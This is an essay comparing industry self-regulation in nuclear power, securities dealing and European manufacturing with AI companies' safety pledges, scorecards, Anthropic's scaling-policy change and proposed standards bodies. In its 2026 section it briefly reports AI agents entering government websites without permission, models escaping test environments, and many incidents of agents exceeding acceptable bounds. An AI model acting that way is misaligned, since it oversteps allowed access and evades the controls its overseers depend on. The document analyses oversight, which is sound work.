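In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down after a minor cooling fault. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, American public support for nuclear energy fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. That December the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to make its plants safer.

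The best-known history of INPO is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the Three Mile Island accident and a dramatic improvement afterwards, with INPO as a powerful force behind it. The companies were hostages of each other because an accident at any plant could ruin the prospects of all the others.

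Shared fate gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but a company can still free ride on the others' care. INPO therefore inspects each plant, using teams that include "peer evaluators" who work at other companies' plants. The teams watch the staff at work, write up the problems and grade the plant, with 5 as the worst grade. INPO then presents its findings in person to the company's top executives, including the chief executive, who is best placed to act on them. A plant with a poor grade gets extra visits and has its next inspection sooner.

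The chief executive can't claim that nobody told him about the problems or dismiss the inspectors as outsiders who don't understand reactors, but he can still ignore them.

### Peach Bottom

INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but its dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania later became public. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a long letter to the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant. A company executive sent a copy to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors (Austin 1988).

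Pate listed three years of warnings. In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance was declining, and told the company's two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront staff who fell short. INPO brought the next inspection forward to December 1985 and graded the plant 5. He wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". The managers were so defensive when INPO presented its findings that Pate sent another letter about their attitude. In April 1986 he met the two top executives privately about a mistake operators had made with the control rods. An inspection that October found some improvement, and the grade rose to 4.

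The NRC made many of the same criticisms, including that the company was defensive, in an assessment it sent in June 1986. In November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. The company responded to all this with two improvement plans and a reorganization, but Austin admitted that these had not dealt with the root causes.

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The operators resented them. According to Pate, the engineers first told the company's managers about the operators' conduct and, when that failed, told the NRC. In March 1987 the agency confirmed that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and on March 31 it ordered the plant to shut down. The NRC (1988) later testified that the sleeping had gone on for some time with supervisors' knowledge.

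The company's own interviews with staff made matters look worse. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights, and said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

Even after the shutdown, the company resisted INPO. At the chief executive's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August 1987 Pate warned a board committee that the plan might well win permission to restart, although nothing fundamental had changed at head office. But the NRC refused to accept that the problems lay mainly with the plant and not with head office. Its chairman gave the executives what a spokesman, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give".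 INPO inspected the plant again in September 1987 and returned it to the lowest grade.

The company also refused at first to let INPO see its interviews. Pate had to argue at length with the chief operating officer before one INPO manager could read them at head office. In January 1988 Pate told the board that the company needed major changes in its corporate culture and enough new people from outside to make them. He also asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and senior NRC officials.

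The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

### How much was due to the regulator

At Peach Bottom, private pressure alone did not work. INPO had identified the problems more than two years before the shutdown, but it could neither make the company fix them nor shut down the reactor itself. In November 1984, the company's insurer had arranged to receive every INPO report on the company's plants. Insurers can raise premiums or withdraw cover, but Pate mentioned no such action.

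However, the NRC had not done much better until March 1987. It had fined the company a total of $485,000 between 1970 and 1987, according to *Nuclear Regulation*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. That was about a five-hundredth of what the shutdown cost. Apart from fines the company could easily afford, the agency had used little except criticism before it shut the plant. It had an inspector based there, but it was the contractors' report that led to the shutdown.

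Companies had reason to doubt that the NRC would act. It had no guidelines for when to shut down a plant, and it left other plants with similar problems running. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) is by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct and picks its examples to make a case. But it quotes one of the NRC's own commissioners, who said in 1985 that he could think of no other regulator "so eager to stymie its own ability to carry out its responsibilities". POGO also complains that since 1984 the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring any improvement.

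If companies doubted that the NRC would close a badly managed plant, fear of closure can explain only part of what INPO achieved before 1987. The shutdown may have done more to strengthen INPO's later influence, because it showed every other company what might follow a run of bad grades. That effect may have faded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* describes how, two decades later, security guards at Peach Bottom slept on duty with their managers' knowledge and the NRC responded far more mildly.

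The companies' shared fate is hard to separate from the government's likely reaction to an accident. After an accident at one plant, the other companies would fear new rules and shutdowns as well as a loss of public trust.

INPO might also have made more use of the regulator. Braithwaite's 1982 scheme would have required the inspectors to tell the agency once the company refused their advice. In Pate's account, INPO took its complaints to the company each time, and he did not ask for his letter to go to the NRC until nine months after the shutdown. Privacy may well have made people franker with INPO's inspectors, but it also protected a company that was ignoring them.

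### The shotgun behind the door

American stockbrokers have long had an industry body with more legal power than INPO. Before 1934, the law treated stock exchanges as private clubs. Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, writes that a congressional committee before the First World War found that the New York Stock Exchange knew about market manipulation and took no effective steps to prevent it. After the crash of 1929, Congress put the exchanges under a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

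At first the SEC let the New York Stock Exchange regulate itself, so the exchange carried on as what Time's *Intellectual on the Spot* called a "gentlemen's club". William O. Douglas, who became SEC chairman in 1937, pushed for reform with public support. The SEC Historical Society's *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC* cites an October 1937 poll in which 69 percent of voters thought government regulation of the exchanges had helped investors.

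Many brokers traded "over the counter", dealing directly with one another instead of through an exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form an association to write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) in 1939. Congress had recently taken control of the exchanges, but the industry was not simply giving in to a threat, because a group of investment bankers had sponsored the law with the SEC.

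Douglas wanted the industry to take the lead while the government kept a shotgun behind the door, "loaded, well oiled, cleaned, ready for use", in the hope of never using it. The SEC (1963) quoted him in a study of the securities markets. He also hoped that brokers would hold one another to ethical standards higher than any law could enforce. But the associations would have only the powers the government chose to give them, and he said explicitly that he did not mean private lawmaking.

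The law also gave the NASD a way to discourage members from resigning. Membership was voluntary, but members could deal with outsiders only on the terms they gave the general public, so a broker who left lost the better terms that members gave one another. At the end of 1962 the NASD had 4,771 members, or 83 percent of registered firms. The firms that stayed out included some large sellers of mutual funds and property investments, which had little to lose because they sold directly to the public. A paper from the libertarian Cato Institute objects that the law had in effect made membership compulsory. This was true for most brokers, and it gave the NASD much of its power over them.

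For a long time the SEC rarely used its powers over the exchanges and the NASD. Jennings called it "a rather tame watchdog" and found that in thirty years it had overridden an exchange's rules only once, in 1941. The SEC's study found that the NASD had acted on excessive price markups, among other abuses, only after officials prodded it. If prodding failed, the SEC could cancel the association's registration, but the study suggested that this "big stick" might be too drastic to use.

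The SEC did win a contest in 1964, when it sought to restrict floor trading, in which members of an exchange trade on its floor for their own profit. Talks with the New York exchange broke down in March, and the exchange then proposed milder changes. The SEC announced that it would write the rule itself, and by early April the exchange had agreed to go along. The threat to write a specific rule was more believable than a threat to close the exchange.

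Before 1975, the SEC could generally respond to a failing self-regulator only by ending its registration or writing new rules, and it rarely took action. Congress added more sanctions that year, and over the next two decades the SEC brought four cases against exchanges and clearing houses, which settle trades. It censured all of them, ordered most to make specific improvements and made one pay a $2 million penalty. Four cases is not many, but the change fits Ayres and Braithwaite's argument that a regulator needs credible penalties in the middle of the pyramid.

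### The dealers' association in the 1990s

By the 1990s the NASD both owned and regulated Nasdaq, the second-largest stock market in the United States. Nasdaq dealers made much of their money from the spread, the gap between the price at which they would buy a share and the higher price at which they would sell it. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar. If the best offers from dealers are to buy a share at $20 and to sell it at $20.25, a customer who buys 1,000 shares and sells them at once loses $250. If one dealer offers to sell at $20.125, the customer loses only $125.

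For many shares, dealers avoided the odd eighths, so the spread could not fall below a quarter of a dollar. Those who broke the convention sometimes got angry phone calls or found that other dealers would not trade with them. The SEC described this in a 1996 report and found that the NASD had known about it for years. In 1990 an NASD committee discussed the convention, which one member called an "ethic", and decided that a trade association should deal with it. In June 1992 a senior executive told the NASD's management that dealers were avoiding odd eighths and pressuring those who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers, but the NASD did not investigate. The next year *Forbes* magazine reported the phone calls, and the same executive told colleagues that he believed this was true.

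In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence that Nasdaq dealers might be tacitly colluding. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) publicly denied the collusion and paid for research to discredit the study.

The dealers had a great deal of control over the body that was supposed to police them, and held most of the seats on its main committees. NASD staff needed permission from a local committee of member firms to discipline a firm, and the same committee then judged the case. The NASD was slow to punish dealers who reported trades late or refused to honour their advertised prices. It was much keener to pursue traders who used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked. It also applied improper tests to firms that wanted to join and were likely to trade that way. An industry body with real power can use it against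 its leading members' competitors.

The SEC opened an inquiry in the autumn of 1994, after the economists' study and a series of lawsuits and newspaper articles. The NASD still insisted that it policed the market closely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Launches Probe of Nasdaq Trading Activity*. The SEC censured the NASD in 1996. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Comes Down Hard on Parent of Nasdaq* called this the agency's harshest action ever against a stock exchange. Without admitting wrongdoing, the NASD agreed to give people from outside the industry a larger role in running it, put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary cases and make its staff more independent of its members. Instead of paying a fine, it agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on better regulation, according to the SEC's annual report (1996).

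This is good evidence that an industry body can fail even when the law requires it to act and a federal agency supervises it. The SEC accepted that it shared responsibility for preventing what happened. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat of a watchful government keeps the self-regulator strict, but the NASD had little reason to fear one. At least four years passed between its committee's discussion and the SEC's inquiry, and outsiders with no official role supplied much of the information that prompted the inquiry.

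The SEC's attention may have made a difference. For most of 1994, firms marked at least 3.6 percent of Nasdaq trades as reported late, compared with 0.09 percent on the New York Stock Exchange. Late that year, the NASD began to enforce the reporting rule better, and the share of late reports fell in 1995. This improvement came well before the settlement, so the investigation may have been enough to prompt it. But newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers were also putting pressure on the NASD at the time.

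After the reforms, the SEC again criticised self-regulators for their oversight of Nasdaq, according to the trade publication Investment Executive, in a case involving sham trades that a firm had allegedly made to collect rebates. In its *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004), the SEC asked for comments on how the whole system should work. In 2007 the NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms and became FINRA, the body that the leading AI companies now want to copy.

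### Paper, PVC and cars in Europe

The SEC had a permanent relationship with the brokers, whereas in Europe the government's main threat was often a law it had not yet passed. The two recycling schemes that Héritier and Lehmkuhl summarised come from a paired study by Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*. Héritier and Eckert chose the paper and PVC industries to find out whether self-regulation needs a government threat to get started, and whether it needs one to work.

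Both schemes began under the threat of legislation, and the government had weak control over both afterwards, so neither the threat nor the level of control can explain why only the paper scheme did well. Héritier and Eckert attribute the difference to market incentives. Paper mills can use waste paper as a raw material, so the industry has a commercial reason to collect it. A firm that gains less from recycling has more reason to do the minimum once the threat has passed.

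Comparing two similar schemes is more informative than studying one because it rules out explanations that apply equally to both, but other differences between the industries could still explain the outcomes. Outside groups had campaigned against PVC, for example, which might have made its managers more defensive or its scheme more of a public relations exercise. With only two industries, nobody can test each difference separately.

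Whether firms need a government threat to act together may also depend on the kind of problem. In a related paper, Eckert and Héritier (2007) ask whether firms always need one, or only when some must bear costs for the benefit of others. Firms might agree on a common label for recyclable waste without pressure, because it saves them all money. They are less likely to agree on who should pay for a new recycling plant.

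European carmakers made a promise that was easier to check. In 1998 their association told the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The Commission had made clear it would consider legislation if they failed. But the target applied to the association's average, so a company that fell behind could hope that others would make up the difference. The industry missed the target, and in 2009 the European Union replaced the promise with a law that gave each manufacturer its own target and made it pay for every gram above it.

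The government carried out its threat against the carmakers, but the first binding targets took effect only in 2012, fourteen years after the promise. A carmaker that expected such a delay had little reason to spend much on cleaner engines in the early years.

### Founding, compliance and results in the three histories

The evidence that government threats matter is strongest for the founding of these bodies. Fear of legislation led to the two recycling schemes and contributed to the car agreement. The NASD could not have taken the form it did without a federal law. INPO is the hardest case to classify, because the accident gave the industry good reasons to act whatever the government did. But nuclear companies already needed federal licences, and they could expect tougher rules if they did nothing. In none of these histories did an industry found a safety body without government involvement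 or the threat of it.

Legal powers alone did not make firms comply. The SEC had power over the NASD for decades but did not use it until outsiders exposed the dealers' conduct. The NRC knew that Peach Bottom was badly run but still waited for a scandal before acting. The European Commission had to start on a new law before it could punish a carmaker. In each case, the firms could go on breaking their promises or neglecting their duties until officials were both informed and willing to act. The paper industry kept its promise under weak control because doing so was profitable, so it is a bad guide to industries where precautions cost a firm more than they earn it.

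The evidence is weakest on results. Rees describes a real improvement in nuclear safety, but every American company with a nuclear plant belonged to INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it for comparison. A federal regulator also oversaw the companies throughout. The car agreement is easier to judge because it set a single numerical target that officials could measure, and the industry missed it. But nobody knows how much higher emissions would have been without the agreement.

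These cases can't show how often a government threat is necessary, because they aren't a random sample. People wrote about Peach Bottom because the NRC closed it. If a private letter from INPO persuaded another company to replace a careless plant manager, there was no shutdown and probably no newspaper story. A history of famous scandals will therefore make private pressure look weaker than it was. It may also make governments look weaker than they were, since an abuse that the SEC stopped privately would be just as easy to miss.

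These case histories also omit industries that faced no threat and never set up a safety body. To find out whether threats are necessary, a researcher would need to list industries with similar risks, including those that did nothing, and see which had a government ready to act. A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. The paper scheme shows that firms sometimes keep a promise that officials barely monitor, and the NASD shows that legal supervision does not guarantee an honest industry body. But none of these cases can show whether an industry body would have succeeded without a government behind it, because they all had government backing.

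## AI companies' safety pledges and their planned standards body

The nuclear operators, stockbrokers and manufacturers in these case histories all faced the threat of government action if they broke their promises. The leading AI companies have faced much less of a threat. Since 2023 they have made a series of safety pledges, often at a government's request, but no American federal agency has been responsible for checking whether they keep them. The Federal Trade Commission, which pursues businesses that deceive the public, may be able to act when a company breaks a public promise. The companies' record of keeping their pledges is short, and researchers have to reconstruct it mostly from what the companies publish about themselves.

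### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made images and sound, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

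The companies said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a system to monitor compliance.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. A company got a point for each question where they found enough public evidence that it had done what it promised.

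The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 25 points out of 30, or 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 4 points, or 13 percent.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A zero means the team found no good public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The problem is worst for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.) A company may not describe its security because doing so would help a thief. It also has a strong commercial reason to guard files that were expensive to make, so its real security may be better than its score.

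Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92 percent on labelling images and sound, but half of them got the points without making any models that produce either. The team also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

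The commitments were vague enough that the two scorers often read them differently. The scorers gave the same answer 76 percent of the time, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement, though two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time because about half the answers were yes.

The scores on individual questions are more informative than the totals because they show that companies did more where it was profitable, as in the European recycling schemes. Every company published what its models can do, which also advertises the models. Companies did less on two measures that attract few customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

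Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. The gap is a poor guide to what the association achieves, because its members are the largest developers and have the staff to write long safety reports. Some of the other companies mostly don't build models, so promises about model weights hardly apply to them.

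Nobody has compared the signatories with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own conduct before they signed. The study therefore provides partial evidence of compliance but does not show whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that scored 80 percent might have done the same things without signing.

### Grading the companies' own rules

Twelve companies went further after an international summit in Seoul in 2024 and published safety frameworks, in which each describes how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. This is the first half of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, without a regulator to approve the rules before they take effect. (California and the European Union have since given these documents some legal weight.)

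Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry is measured against those with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most companies had promised much less than their competitors showed was possible.

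The scores rate the companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The wording still matters because a vague promise is hard to break. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for serious decisions such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept. Under Braithwaite's scheme, a regulator could have sent such vague rules back.

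Several companies also measure risk relative to what their competitors are doing. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking their own rules.

The most recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, which cover conduct as well as written policy. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

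Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers had less evidence about them. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, because their customers can add their own safety controls. The exact grades depend heavily on what the reviewers consider important.

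The index is more useful on who inside a company can block a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks made no provision for internal audit. In Braithwaite's scheme, the government would learn whenever managers overruled their own inspectors, but an AI company can overrule its safety staff's advice against a release without anyone outside finding out.

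### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards a model at each level would need, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. If the company couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed this commitment. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Under the new policy, the company publishes a safety roadmap and reports on its models' risks, with provisions for outside review.

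The company's main reason was that its competitors had not made the same commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

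*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, points out that the policy had always allowed for this. Earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this reading, Anthropic broke no promise, because its promise to pause was always conditional. The defence also concedes that people could easily have thought the commitment was firmer.

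This resembles the free-rider problem in the example of the ten firms, but it may be milder and have a different solution. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to pause. If both pause, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a company that pauses alone gets 0. Their choices depend on how much a company gains by racing alone. If capturing the whole market is worth 5, each company does better to race whatever the other does, and only a penalty will stop them.

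But suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because even the winner has to live with the danger. Each company would then rather pause, as long as the other does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. No penalty is needed if each company can reliably check that the other has paused, and a private body might be able to provide that check.

Anthropic's decision doesn't reveal which of these games the companies are in, because in both a company that expects its rival to race will race too. Public statements point towards the assurance game. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. However, a company that intended to race could safely say the same if it expected those conditions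 never to be met. The statements also leave open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

To its credit, Anthropic changed its rule openly instead of ignoring it, but the ease of the change is a weakness of self-regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the pause commitment had been removed. Some of that is the flexibility that defenders of self-regulation value, since AI changes quickly. But a company that can rewrite its rules whenever it likes never has to break them. Under Braithwaite's scheme, Anthropic would have had to persuade a regulator to accept the weaker version, and outsiders could have objected before the regulator decided.

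A regulator might have accepted Anthropic's argument. If the fastest competitor is abroad, a national government can make the same argument and prefer a careful company at home to a careless one elsewhere. A government threat solves the problem only among the companies that the government has power over.

The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own. Four companies are too few for statistical analysis, but all four had made a burdensome promise that nobody could enforce, and all four loosened it as competition grew. This is the best evidence from the AI industry that companies comply less without a backstop.

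### Restraint and accidents in 2026

AI companies have sometimes held back without a law requiring it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of that month over safety concerns. The cancellation was probably more than public relations, because cancelling a finished product is expensive.

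OpenAI had its own reasons for caution, since another incident like the one it had admitted that month would have hurt it badly. Its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got into government websites in Australia and the United States without permission. Similar self-interest may explain why Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. But wanting to avoid embarrassment may not lead a company to guard against a danger that would appear only years later or through someone else's misuse of its model.

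Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the four companies with the highest grades in the July index, all confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. These companies run some of the most capable models, probably test them more, and may admit to more incidents, as King and Lenox suspected of Responsible Care's members. The escapes are therefore not good evidence that more careful companies are more dangerous.

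Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out, or how often the same thing happened at companies that weren't looking. The public record therefore can't show whether the companies' pledges have made AI safer.

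### Proposals for a supervised body

By the spring of 2026, several people had concluded that the companies needed a common body to set and enforce rules. In April, Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, used Anthropic's change of policy as his main example in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had no choice, because a company that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers and investors.

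Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above certain thresholds to join the industry body. The thresholds might depend on computing power, revenue and research spending. The agency would recognise the existing Frontier Model Forum as that body. It would have the final say over the Forum's rules and penalties, partly because the American constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to a private group. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Fees from the companies would fund the whole system, so the body could offer market salaries.

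Suppose a member's new model scores above a set level on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. The rules would require the company to run further specified tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, the company would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model, fine the company and, in an extreme case, bar the company from operating. If the body did nothing, the agency could go to court to have the model suspended.

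This means a company could be punished for missing a test, before any damage occurs, and the threat applies to the individual company as well as the industry. Small changes to the rules, such as a new version of a test, could take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need public comment and approval, and Thomas wants the law to require both within months.

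He accepts that the industry might capture such a body. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. He answers that a dozen companies are easier to watch, and that they already influence policy through lobbying the public can't see. He doubts that large companies could use the rules to keep out small ones, because building a frontier model costs billions of dollars whatever the rules are.

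The first answer is only partly convincing, because the size of the stockbrokers' association had little to do with its failure to police its dealers in the 1990s. With a dozen members on the board, the independent directors and the agency would have to be strong from the start. Thomas does apply lessons from the scandal, proposing guaranteed seats for independent directors and protection for whistleblowers.

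Thomas describes another design, called regulatory markets, in which the government sets up an expert group to set the required outcomes and license private auditors. A company needs an auditor's approval before it releases a model. A Californian bill, SB-813, which was pending in April, would have a public commission license private verifiers, and companies that chose to have their models verified could receive some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that the companies most inclined to skimp on safety can stay out of a voluntary scheme. They probably would, though protection from lawsuits may attract a company that fears a large claim. It also lets the state offer an incentive where it lacks a threat.

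In July, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for the United States to create an organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, since the work would need expensive computers and highly paid scientists. He wanted the body to have American government backing, and ETV Bharat reports that he suggested either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA.

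### How the state dropped out of the plan

The three companies' Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) grew out of Hassabis's proposal, but without the government backing he had asked for. According to 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the draft White House order for a public-private body stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

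That instruction makes SAFA a less clear test of whether firms will found a body without a threat. No law was close to passing, and President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". But the White House had left open the possibility of acting later, and the companies may hope that any law will be based on what they agree now. They were also under public pressure after a run of accidents and resignations, much as the nuclear companies were after Three Mile Island. If the companies do establish SAFA, it would still be a better example of founding without a direct threat than any of the older industry bodies.

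The companies aimed to launch the standards body at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and no launch had been reported by early December. In September, the working group was still discussing possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and had not yet approached some of them.

SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out what a company has to do to meet the safety promises it has already made. This would address one of the main complaints of Wang and colleagues, who found the 2023 commitments too vague to score with confidence.

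The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the group think it has too few resources to test increasingly complex models. It is also unclear who would belong to SAFA. Meta and many developers of open models would probably stay outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA might cover them later if their models became capable enough, but this would have little effect unless it could make unwilling companies cooperate.

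The table compares the four designs. For SB-813 it follows Thomas's description.

| Plan | Who writes the rules | Who tests models | Who can punish a company | Who acts if the body fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised body | The industry body, with a federal agency's approval | Companies, with checks by the body or outside auditors | The body, by fines, suspension or a ban | The federal agency, which can also go to court |
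| California's SB-813 | A public commission | Licensed private verifiers | Verifiers can withhold protection from lawsuits | The commission that licenses them |
| Hassabis's proposal | A standards body with US backing | The body, before release | Depends on the form the body takes | Depends on the form; on the FINRA model, a federal agency |
| SAFA as reported | SAFA | Outside testers, and perhaps SAFA | Not settled | Nobody |

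The companies say they are basing SAFA on FINRA. But a company expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models, whereas a broker expelled from FINRA can't do business with the public.

Without a law behind it, SAFA also lacks permission to do some of what a strong industry body does. Competitors who agree to delay their products, or to shut out a company that won't cooperate, risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption so that the leading companies can coordinate on safety. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

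Thomas's plan avoids this difficulty because Congress would authorise the coordination. The state would then protect firms that cooperate from its own competition law and threaten firms that cheat.

Ferguson's suspicion has some basis. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. The dealers who ran the stockbrokers' association used its powers against traders they disliked. SAFA's founders would decide which models count as frontier models, and so which of their competitors had to submit to evaluation. Gomez's company competes with them, so he is not neutral, but an outside agency with a veto over the rules would address much of his objection.

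Another doubt comes from someone who worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also helped to found. According to 李, this person questions whether such organisations solve the problem at all, because companies and policymakers sometimes create them in response to public worry. The adverse selection argument supports a similar doubt about bodies that don't test their members and can't expel them.

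### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, days after the first reports of SAFA's plans, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four layers of control are internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

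Meta signed although Zuckerberg had rejected coordination among the companies, and Nvidia signed although Huang had opposed new rules. The terms help explain why, since each company polices itself, hires its own auditor and answers to its own board. None of those four layers requires it to accept a standard written by its competitors.

Officials met the companies on 3 December to agree dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA. It is also to announce by then how it will introduce controls to monitor for models getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

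This improves on the 2023 commitments in at least one way, because anyone will be able to see whether a company announced its process by the end of December. Officials have also held a meeting about progress, which is more follow-up than the 2023 promises had. Wang and colleagues had asked for commitments that were specific and that the public could verify.

But the steps concern staff and procedures, so a company could meet every deadline and still release a dangerous model. Responsible Care's audits had the same limitation. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against beyond what the company chooses. Because each company hires its own auditor, it can look for a lenient one unless SAFA or another body decides who is qualified.

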